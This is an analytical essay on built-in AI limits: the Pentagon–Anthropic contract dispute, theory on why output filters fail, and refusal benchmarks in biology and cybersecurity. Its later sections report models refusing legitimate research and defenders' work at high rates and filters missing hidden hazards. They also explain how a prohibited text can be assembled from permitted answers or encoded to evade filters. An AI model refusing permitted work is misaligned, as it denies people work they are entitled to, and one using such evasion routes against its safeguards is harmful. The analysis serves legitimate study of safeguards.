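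This criticism applies more to Anthropic's refusals and classifiers than to its dispute with the Pentagon. By the group's own account, Anthropic asked for a contract term prohibiting the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Pentagon refused. A contract is a social control, and Anthropic would have had little reason to fight for one if it had trusted the model to enforce the ban.

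The group is more persuasive about what safety in a model can achieve. Reliability and careful analysis make a model better for civilian users but also more attractive for intelligence work. Improving these qualities does not help settle who should use the model, or for what.

The group also concedes that companies' internal safety rules are often more detailed and technically grounded than people assume, and that companies are often quicker than governments to add safeguards. It wants companies to have a larger part in governing AI, provided they are transparent and accountable. But it worries that goodwill does not last under pressure, since a competitor can accept the terms that a more careful company refused. It therefore calls for laws that reward companies for keeping meaningful standards and protect them from retaliation when they resist unreasonable demands.

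### A weak thesis and a strong one

Critics of built-in limits make two claims that are easy to confuse. The weak thesis is that limits in the model are not enough. The strong thesis is that they are largely misplaced, so most of the effort should go elsewhere.

Almost everyone accepts the weak thesis, including people who want stricter models. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) calls for hard limits on what models may do, even under deliberate attack, but it combines controls on training data, the trained model and the running system because any one of them can fail. O'Keefe's reply also fits the weak thesis, as does the work of McDermid and colleagues, who want people who test models and those who test finished systems to learn from each other. Anthropic and OpenAI accept the thesis in practice when they vet users.

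The Knight Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling but does not try to settle the debate. It compares a narrow focus on models to building a $14.5 billion flood-control system in response to Hurricane Katrina. The failed levee was only one cause of the deaths; weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure also contributed. The comparison supports the weak thesis, since New Orleans did need better levees.

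Narayanan and Kapoor hold the strong thesis about misuse, except for content that is harmful in itself, although their recent talk of a portfolio brings them closer to the weak thesis. Wang and colleagues hold a version of the strong thesis for legislation, subject to their three conditions. The Internet Governance Project comes close to the strong thesis when it criticises Anthropic, but moves away from it when it praises companies' safety rules.

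The strong thesis is convincing for phishing, because blocking the requests would seriously hinder honest users and decades of work have produced good defences outside the model. Blocking requests that could aid surveillance by a government agency would hinder honest users just as much, but the defence outside the model would have to be a law that binds the agency and a body able to enforce it. Where these are missing, a developer's refusal may be one of the few obstacles left, though a crude one.

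## The case for any lawful use, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense prefers a contract standard called "any lawful use," which lets the customer use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits set by the developer. Anthropic refused to accept the standard without two exceptions, and the resulting dispute has gone through two federal courts.

### The argument for the standard

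Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the standard general policy in a January 9, 2026 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the administration's current name for the Department of Defense.

Most of the memo is about speed. Hegseth wants to give commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff, and to have new models in use within 30 days of their public release. One project is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A model is imperfectly aligned if it does not reliably do what people intend.

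The memo covers both how developers train their models and the written rules they set for using them. The department may not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and it must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave procurement officials 180 days to put any-lawful-use language into every contract for AI services.

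The memo offers little argument for this policy, but the policy's supporters have made the case elsewhere. Joel Thayer is a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters choose the president, who appoints the defense secretary, and Congress and the courts can check both. Voters did not elect Anthropic's executives and cannot remove them if their limits turn out badly. On this view, a supplier that finds the law too loose should try to get it changed, like anyone else.

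A model that refuses in the middle of an operation is also dangerous. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The worry has a sound technical basis, because refusals can depend on wording, as the fireworks question put to OpenAI's o3 showed. Soldiers ask about explosives, targets and enemy networks for their work, so their requests look like the ones that safeguards for the public are meant to stop. A mistaken refusal that would delay a civilian by a few minutes could lead to deaths if the user is under attack.

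The department also buys from many companies. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). If each company set its own exclusions, officers would have to know which models they could use for each task, and military lawyers would have to interpret eight sets of company rules.

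All of this assumes the law is a sufficient limit. Some of the rules that bind the military are in statutes, but others are the department's own, and the memo sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. In June, President Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, NSPM-11 holds commanders and agency directors accountable and bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". But a president can withdraw such a memorandum about as easily as a company can drop a voluntary safeguard.

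### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Neither side contests most of the facts in it.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through partner companies' platforms. A Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's rules for military users banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without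 a human decision.

In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its whole workforce. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Hegseth's January memo then made the Pentagon's demand a rule for all suppliers.

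On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from certain contracts as a danger to national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, on the ground that Claude was essential to national security. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

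At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and ordered that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

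On March 2, the next business day, Michael completed a four-page memo explaining why Anthropic was a risk. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated it as one under a 2011 statute on the supply of national-security systems and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on March 9. It estimated that the measures, if they stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Many smaller developers could not survive a loss of that size.

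### What was in the contract, the usage policy and the model

The Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating a contract. The Pentagon wanted a clause that permitted all lawful uses, and Anthropic wanted two exceptions to it. News reports often confuse such contract terms with limits in the software. Reuters, for instance, writes that Anthropic "refused to remove guardrails", which sounds as if the company had declined to take something out of its software.

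The exceptions came from Anthropic's usage policy. The companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to a military version of this policy, which was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Judge Lin describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or see how the Pentagon used the model.

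The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic can still train a model to decline certain requests, but once the model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. Any change requires replacing the whole model with a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers must test first.

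The danger of a refusal during an operation therefore comes from the model's training and filters. Lin's order describes a case from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The episode is good evidence that limits designed for the public can obstruct legitimate government work. But Lin's account does not connect it with the two bans, and an any-lawful-use clause would not have prevented it, because a contract does not change how a model has been trained.

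A ban written only into a contract cannot stop a model from working, but people can disagree about what it covers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the appeals judges cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation that was under way. Lin describes what seems to be the same episode, in which an Anthropic executive questioned the use in a conversation with a software vendor. According to Lin, the government did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

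Michael gave a more troubling example in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. An officer with minutes to act could hardly rely on such a call. Michael's account is the best support for Hegseth's charge that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, although the arrangement would have covered only the two banned uses.

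### Whether the government retaliated

Lin ruled on August 27, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on September 25. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the appeals court, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. Both rulings left intact the Pentagon's right to insist on any lawful use and to buy elsewhere if a company refuses. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The courts had to decide whether the government could go further and label the company a security risk.

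Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, which the First Amendment forbids. Much of her evidence came from officials' own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in a post. Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The timing also supported her finding, because the two bans had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for secret work. The record contained no supply chain concern about Anthropic until the argument became public.

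The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin disagreed, partly because government lawyers had also told her they feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said. She concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by signing. That somewhat overstates the point, since a supplier that had accepted the terms would have given the Pentagon less reason to distrust it. The posts and the memo are better evidence of retaliation.

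In the D.C. Circuit, a majority of Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao found no retaliation. As Stanciuc reports, they held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported more AI regulation. They also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion, whereas Lin had found that it received no meaningful notice before the government acted.

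The findings on retaliation conflict less than they seem, because the courts reviewed different measures. The appeals court considered only the designation under the 2018 law. Lin also considered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors, which government lawyers conceded had no basis in any statute. A buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can normally stop buying, but banning the seller's unrelated trade with other companies looks much more like punishment.

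Lin's ruling also protects developers less than it may appear to. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Guariglia (2026) notes that Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about how others may use its technology are themselves protected speech. A developer that keeps a restriction without speaking publicly about it may therefore have a weaker claim than Anthropic had. Guariglia writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in court.

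### Whether the risk was real

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". By the time Lin ruled, the government had stopped defending this claim because it could not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model after delivery. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. According to ABC News, Justice Department lawyers said at a July hearing that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would hardware.

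Lin was not persuaded. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the Pentagon itself decides when to install a new version. The government's remaining claim was that Anthropic could not be trusted, but officials had not acted as if they believed it. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and Michael had tried to close a deal the day after the designation. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and according to news reports Lin cites, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

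The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude presented a risk covered by the law. According to Stanciuc, the judges noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude to prevent it from doing certain tasks, and that these restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. A risk of this kind can come from a model that works exactly as its developer openly designed it, without any secret sabotage.

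The two laws also differ in their wording. The 2011 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a company's open position on contract terms. In the 2018 law, the phrase is "otherwise manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither word, on this reading, requires a bad motive, so the majority considered Anthropic's conduct rather than its reasons.

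The two courts were largely answering different questions, so both could be right about the facts. Lin found no reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The majority asked whether Claude might fail to do what the Pentagon wanted, and there was some evidence that it might.

But the majority's concern applies to far more companies than Anthropic. At the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit every leading language model, and other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic differed in its contract position, which has no effect on how the model runs.

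### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She used the same rules of interpretation and the law's legislative history to conclude that Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

Henderson also said that, under the majority's reading, a contractor would count as a supply chain risk as soon as it was willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. Software companies routinely license their products with restrictions on use. CCIA argues that the majority's reading turns the 2018 law from a protection against foreign espionage into a way to pressure suppliers. CCIA has an interest in the outcome, since its members sell to the government, but its objection is strong. The Pentagon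 can already reject terms it dislikes by not buying, and the designation also penalizes the supplier for proposing them.

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The Pentagon declined to comment on the petition because the case was pending. In the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements point the other way. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), also in Lawfare, says the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour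 of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the military and its contractors may not use Claude in military work. Lin struck down the designation under the 2011 law and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

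The litigation gives some evidence on whether the chain of command follows the law. The 2011 law requires the defense secretary to consider less intrusive measures first, and Lin found no sign that Hegseth had done so. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with the company he was assessing. Nobody inside the department stopped the designation for these reasons. Lin provided an outside check by temporarily blocking the measures before her within a month. But in April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, weighing the financial harm to "a single private company" against the problem of judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict". Courts may therefore defer most to the military when its use of AI has the gravest consequences.

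### Autonomous weapons and the reliability of current models

Anthropic defended its ban on fully autonomous weapons mainly by arguing that current AI is not reliable enough for them. Amodei wrote in the February statement that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". In a January email to Michael, he said that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess how the Pentagon runs operations.

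This is a form of the argument that the developer knows best where a model fails. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, a later model, the people who caught the errors were mostly specialists, and a fully autonomous weapon has no specialist to catch an error before it attacks.

The Pentagon can reply that it tests each model itself before use, and that weighing the risks of imperfect weapons is the job of military officials. Katsas takes a similar view, writing in a passage quoted in Stanciuc's report that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". But the government's own case against Anthropic weakens this reply. If AI models are too opaque for the Pentagon to tell whether a supplier has tampered with one, its tests are also a poor guide to how a model will behave in a battle that nobody foresaw. The unpredictability that worried Katsas is at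 least as good a reason to keep a model from deciding whom to kill as it is to distrust one that might refuse an order.

Anthropic's argument also has limits. A developer's knowledge of its model's failures justifies a warning, but Anthropic could have given the Pentagon its test results and let it decide. To justify a ban, Anthropic also has to claim that a supplier may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. That claim is reasonable enough when the buyer can go elsewhere, as Hegseth said the Pentagon could. The case for the ban will also weaken as models become more reliable, and at some point Anthropic would have to lift it or find another reason to keep it.

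### Surveillance that the law permits

Reliability is a smaller part of Anthropic's case for the ban on mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", but its main argument was about the law. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

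The argument is that American privacy law mostly controls how the government obtains information, and the rules on analysing it afterwards are much looser. Agencies maintain that the warrant rule for phone locations does not cover data they buy. Labour costs were long a limit too, because a government could buy records on millions of people but could not pay enough analysts to read them all. A language model removes much of that cost.

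In the earlier example, an agency profiles protesters from purchased records. Agencies consider the purchase lawful, and no statute clearly forbids the analysis, so a contract for any lawful use would allow the work. Yet the profiles could reveal as much as phone records that the agency would have needed a warrant to obtain. Anthropic's objection was narrower than the word "surveillance" suggests, since it reportedly covered bulk commercial data on Americans but not material collected under foreign-intelligence law.

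Both sides seem to agree that the ban matters only where the law is silent or permissive. In his memo, Michael complained of terms that "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Trump's June memorandum does not close the gap, because its ban on unlawful surveillance does not restrict lawful surveillance. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the surveillance clause as a change from earlier directives, which had no such restrictions. The word "unauthorized" in the clause may add a further limit, although the officials who give the authorisation belong to the same executive branch.

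Supporters of allowing any lawful use can answer that Congress should close the gap, even though the House's 2024 bill on purchased data stalled in the Senate. They can add that a company that forbids what legislators have left legal makes public policy without a vote, and that the next company might use the same power to block an operation most voters support. This argument is persuasive as a general rule about suppliers, but Congress's failure to forbid something doesn't oblige a particular company to help with it. Anthropic's ban also left the Pentagon free to do the analysis with another supplier's model or its own staff.

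According to the Internet Governance Project, the Pentagon refused a contract term against the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information. The refusal is only weak evidence that the Pentagon planned to collect such information, because it objected on principle to any supplier's limits on lawful use. But the refusal does mean that the contract would have given Americans no protection beyond existing law.

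That law is also hard for individuals to enforce. Anthropic knew what the government had done to it, could afford to sue in two courts, and still got a mixed result. If an agency analyses someone's purchased records on a classified network, that person will probably never find out, and so has little chance of bringing a case.

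## Whether a model can tell permitted from prohibited use

Anthropic wrote its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons into a contract, so they did not depend on Claude detecting either use. A limit built into a model does depend on detecting prohibited use from the text, files and account records that reach the developer. Sometimes this information is enough. For example, a request to make a toxin more harmful that mentions no defensive or medical aim contains most of what a filter needs to classify it. In other cases, the model receives the same or nearly the same material whether the use is permitted or prohibited.

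### Three ways the difference disappears

One request can serve two purposes, as the request to link personal records did. Such an ambiguity led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models in June 2026. Michael Aaron Cody recounts in Foreign Policy in Focus that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because users could supposedly jailbreak them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak was a request to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic was using the same model to do that work in its own project to repair open-source software. The government lifted the order after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards.

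A request to break into a named company differs from a request to repair a program, so Cody goes too far in concluding that the technology itself makes no distinction between attack and defence. But both jobs start with finding a flaw, and the requests at that stage can be identical.

Harmless requests can also add up to a prohibited use. An agency could ask a model to match telephone numbers to names on Monday, summarise travel bookings on Tuesday, and list the regular visitors to an address on Wednesday. Each request is ordinary office work, but if the records all concern the same protesters, the three answers together make up the profiles that a ban on surveillance is meant to prevent.

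Sometimes people decide how to use a model's output only after the model has produced it. Someone who requests a list of flaws in a hospital's software may not have decided whether to give it to the people who repair the software or to someone who sells unauthorized access. A foreign-intelligence analyst may lawfully use a model to profile a smuggling network, and a year later another agency may obtain the file and search it for citizens. Even if the analyst stated the purpose honestly, the model could not have detected a purpose that nobody had formed yet. Once the file is stored, only whoever controls it can enforce a limit on its use.

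### What the theory proves

Two groups of computer scientists have tried to prove that filters have limits in principle. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, studied filters that judge a text by its meaning. In one part of the paper, they use Rice's theorem, an established result in computer science, to show that nobody can build a filter that blocks every program with malicious behaviour and passes all others. The theorem holds that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour falls in a given class, unless the class covers all programs or none. It assumes idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real ones, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

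Their other main result covers texts of limited length. They assume that a model can rewrite its output in any reversible way a user specifies, and that a text counts as prohibited if the reader can turn it back into a prohibited one. If the filter has no information about which conversions the reader can perform, any text might stand for any other, and the only consistent policies are to allow everything or forbid everything.

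This result concerns guarantees, and a filter that fails in the worst case may still stop most of the people who try to misuse a model. Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user who knows how the parts of a prohibited text fit together can assemble it from permitted answers, whatever kind of filter the developer uses. They recommend that developers treat the problem as one of computer security and rely on access controls and user monitoring.

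Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter outside the model cannot always be both fast and reliable. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts for which no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles exist that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. It also assumes that the filter has less computing time than the model, which is realistic because a filter that needed as much computation as the model would roughly double the total for every answer.

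A companion result shows that for every model, there is a second model of similar speed whose harmful outputs, under some standard of harm, no efficient filter can tell from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the models.

These theorems show that some models defeat every outside filter, but they don't show that Claude or GPT does. Ball and colleagues call the model they constructed contrived, though they note that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked contrived have later led to real thefts. Their proof also concerns filters without full access to the model's internals, so it does not directly cover the probe in Anthropic's newer filters, which reads the main model's activations. Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. If they are right, this is a reason not to rely on a low-compute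 filter around an untrusted model, but it is also a reason to train the model itself to judge well, which is still a model-level restriction.

Both papers mostly treat harm as a property of the text, and examine whether a filter can tell harmful answers from harmless ones. In dual-use work, however, the same answer can be permitted for one user and prohibited for another. Even a filter that judged text perfectly could not use the answer alone to tell permitted from prohibited use.

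### Rare misuse and wrong flags

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are for a prohibited use. A classifier catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, so it flags 95 prohibited requests and 9,999 permitted ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged requests are prohibited, although the classifier labels 99 percent of all requests correctly.

If the developer reduces the wrong flags to 0.01 percent, the classifier flags about 100 permitted requests along with the 95 prohibited ones. Now nearly half of the flags are correct. The general formula for the share of flagged requests that are prohibited is

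share = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the proportion of all requests that are prohibited, t is the proportion of prohibited requests that the classifier catches, and f is the proportion of permitted requests that it wrongly flags. When π is very small, the result depends mostly on f.

Common kinds of misuse are easier to handle. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) puts harassment at 0.88 percent of one service's traffic. At that rate, about 46 percent of flags would be correct even for the classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted requests. Attempts to build a biological weapon are presumably far rarer.

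Developers can achieve low rates of wrong flags. The filter that Anthropic tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 500 requests in a million. If 100 in a million were prohibited, at most a fifth of those flags could have been correct. Whether that is accurate enough depends on what happens after a flag. A wrong flag does little harm if it sends a chemistry student to a weaker model, but a great deal if it closes an account or prompts a report to the police.

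An error rate this low is possible only if prohibited requests look different from permitted ones. Suppose instead that a bank's investigator and an agency watching protesters send the same words with the same kinds of files. A classifier has no basis for telling the two requests apart, so it flags both with the same probability, even if it decides partly at random. Then t equals f and the formula reduces to π, so flagged requests are no more likely to be prohibited than unflagged ones. To catch 95 of the 100 prohibited requests, the service would have to block 949,905 permitted ones. A more capable model would do no better, because nothing in the requests distinguishes the two uses.

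Separating permitted from prohibited use requires a fact from outside the request that prohibited users cannot supply as easily as permitted users can. If 90 percent of permitted requests but only 10 percent of prohibited ones came with a valid court case number, refusing every request without one would stop 90 of the 100 prohibited requests and turn away 99,990 permitted ones. That would be a large improvement, though it would still refuse many permitted requests. If anyone could type in a plausible number and nobody checked it, the two percentages would converge and the improvement would disappear.

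Real requests are seldom identical, and how much they overlap differs from field to field.

### Biology

Biology requests often reveal a good deal because they name an organism or a protein. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in each set describe the same task and differ only in the target: a human protein with no security concerns, a protein from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, or one from a toxin or an organism under special government controls. Each model answered each prompt five times.

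The models refused between 0 and 91.5 percent of the harmless prompts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent. Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model separates the groups by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless prompts from its rate on the most sensitive ones, which is t − f in the notation above. A model that refused all of the most sensitive prompts and none of the harmless ones would score 1, and a model that refused both at the same rate would score 0.

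xAI's Grok 4.20 did best, with a score of 0.787. It refused 81.7 percent of the most sensitive prompts and 3.0 percent of the harmless ones. Opus 4.7 scored 0.234. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had already refused all of the most sensitive prompts, so Opus 4.7's additional refusals were all of less sensitive prompts, and mostly of harmless ones. A developer can therefore make a model stricter while making it worse at telling sensitive prompts from harmless ones.

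Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts with no defensive or medical purpose. Grok and six other models refused these on every attempt. Together with Grok's low refusal rate on harmless prompts, this is good evidence that a model can tell openly harmful biology prompts from harmless ones by the text alone.

Intermediate cases are less clear. Even the most sensitive prompts in the main test describe legitimate research. For example, a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin might become a treatment for poisoning. Grok's high score therefore shows that it can identify dangerous organisms, but not that it can identify people with bad intentions. Some of the refusals that raised its score would have obstructed useful work.

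*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite situation, in which the danger is hidden. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard, usually in an attached data file. One routine task asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, similar to those researchers look for when developing antivenom. One hazardous task asks for ordinary advice on producing a protein, and only the attached sequence shows that the protein is toxic.

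Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. These refused between 7 and 74 percent of routine tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The two rates rose together, with a correlation of 0.91, so the combinations that refused more hazardous tasks mostly did so by refusing more tasks of both kinds.

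Most of the refusals came from the providers' filters before the model had read the files. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4 percent. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters are triggered by words such as "pathogen" and depend little on the underlying biology. They add that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that a strict developer might reasonably refuse some. Even so, a filter should not block the antivenom work while letting the toxin through.

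These failures were avoidable, because the evidence of danger was in the files and a better system could have found it. Anthropic's success in narrowing its biology filter for Fable 5 also suggests that developers can still improve. Biology is therefore a poor example of permitted and prohibited use being inseparable, except where the organism, method and data are the same in both.

### Cybersecurity

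Permitted and prohibited use are harder to tell apart in security work, because defenders study the attacker's tools, reproduce the attacker's methods and use the attacker's vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 prompts from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a legitimate defender, so every refusal was a mistake. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of the prompts, with vague and evasive answers counted as refusals. They refused 43.8 percent of requests for help hardening systems against attack and 34.3 percent of those for analysing malicious software, but none for reading logs, which requires little of the attackers' language.

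The models refused 30.5 percent of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of other prompts. Part of that difference may reflect the tasks themselves, since these words are more common in sensitive work. The models also refused 21.8 percent of prompts stating that the work was authorised. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statement but kept the task, the rate fell to 13.7 percent. They attribute this to the models having learned to treat such statements as a warning sign, because attackers often make them falsely.

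Newer models behave differently but not much better. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested ten of them on three separate tasks for each of 430 known software flaws. The models had to find and explain the flaw, build a minimal demonstration that it is real (a proof of concept), and write an exploit that achieves something an attacker would want, such as running code on the victim's machine. Security teams need demonstrations to confirm a flaw and test a repair, but some demonstrations are nearly complete exploits. Three security experts therefore rated each demonstration from 1 (only shows that someone can trigger the flaw) to 4 (already does what an attacker wants). Saebo and colleagues count all explanations, and demonstrations rated 1 or 2, as safe and everything else as risky.

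Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request. They also refused 28 to 62 percent of the safe ones, including all 157 of the safer demonstrations. The other two closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, answered some risky requests and distinguished poorly between the safer and more dangerous demonstrations. Opus 4.8 refused 93.0 percent of the safer demonstrations but only 75.8 percent of the more dangerous ones. The three open-weight models refused almost no requests.

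Saebo and colleagues score each model by adding the share of safe requests it answers to the share of risky requests it refuses, then subtracting 1. This is the same t − f that Weidener and colleagues use. A rule that looks only at the type of job, answering every request for an explanation and refusing every request for a demonstration or exploit, would score 0.733. None of the ten models did better than this, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724.

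Some of this reflects policy more than ability. Providers' filters produced 99.5 percent of the closed models' refusals, and a provider may have decided to block all demonstrations for unverified users. The requests did contain information that a finer filter could use, because the experts' ratings track danger. When Saebo and colleagues gave DeepSeek's model a working demonstration with the highest rating, the number of flaws for which it wrote the full exploit rose from 15 to 26 out of 27. But any two experts gave the same rating only 52.5 percent of the time, and they agreed on whether a demonstration was safe 82.4 percent of the time. A filter trained on such judgments will inherit the disagreement.

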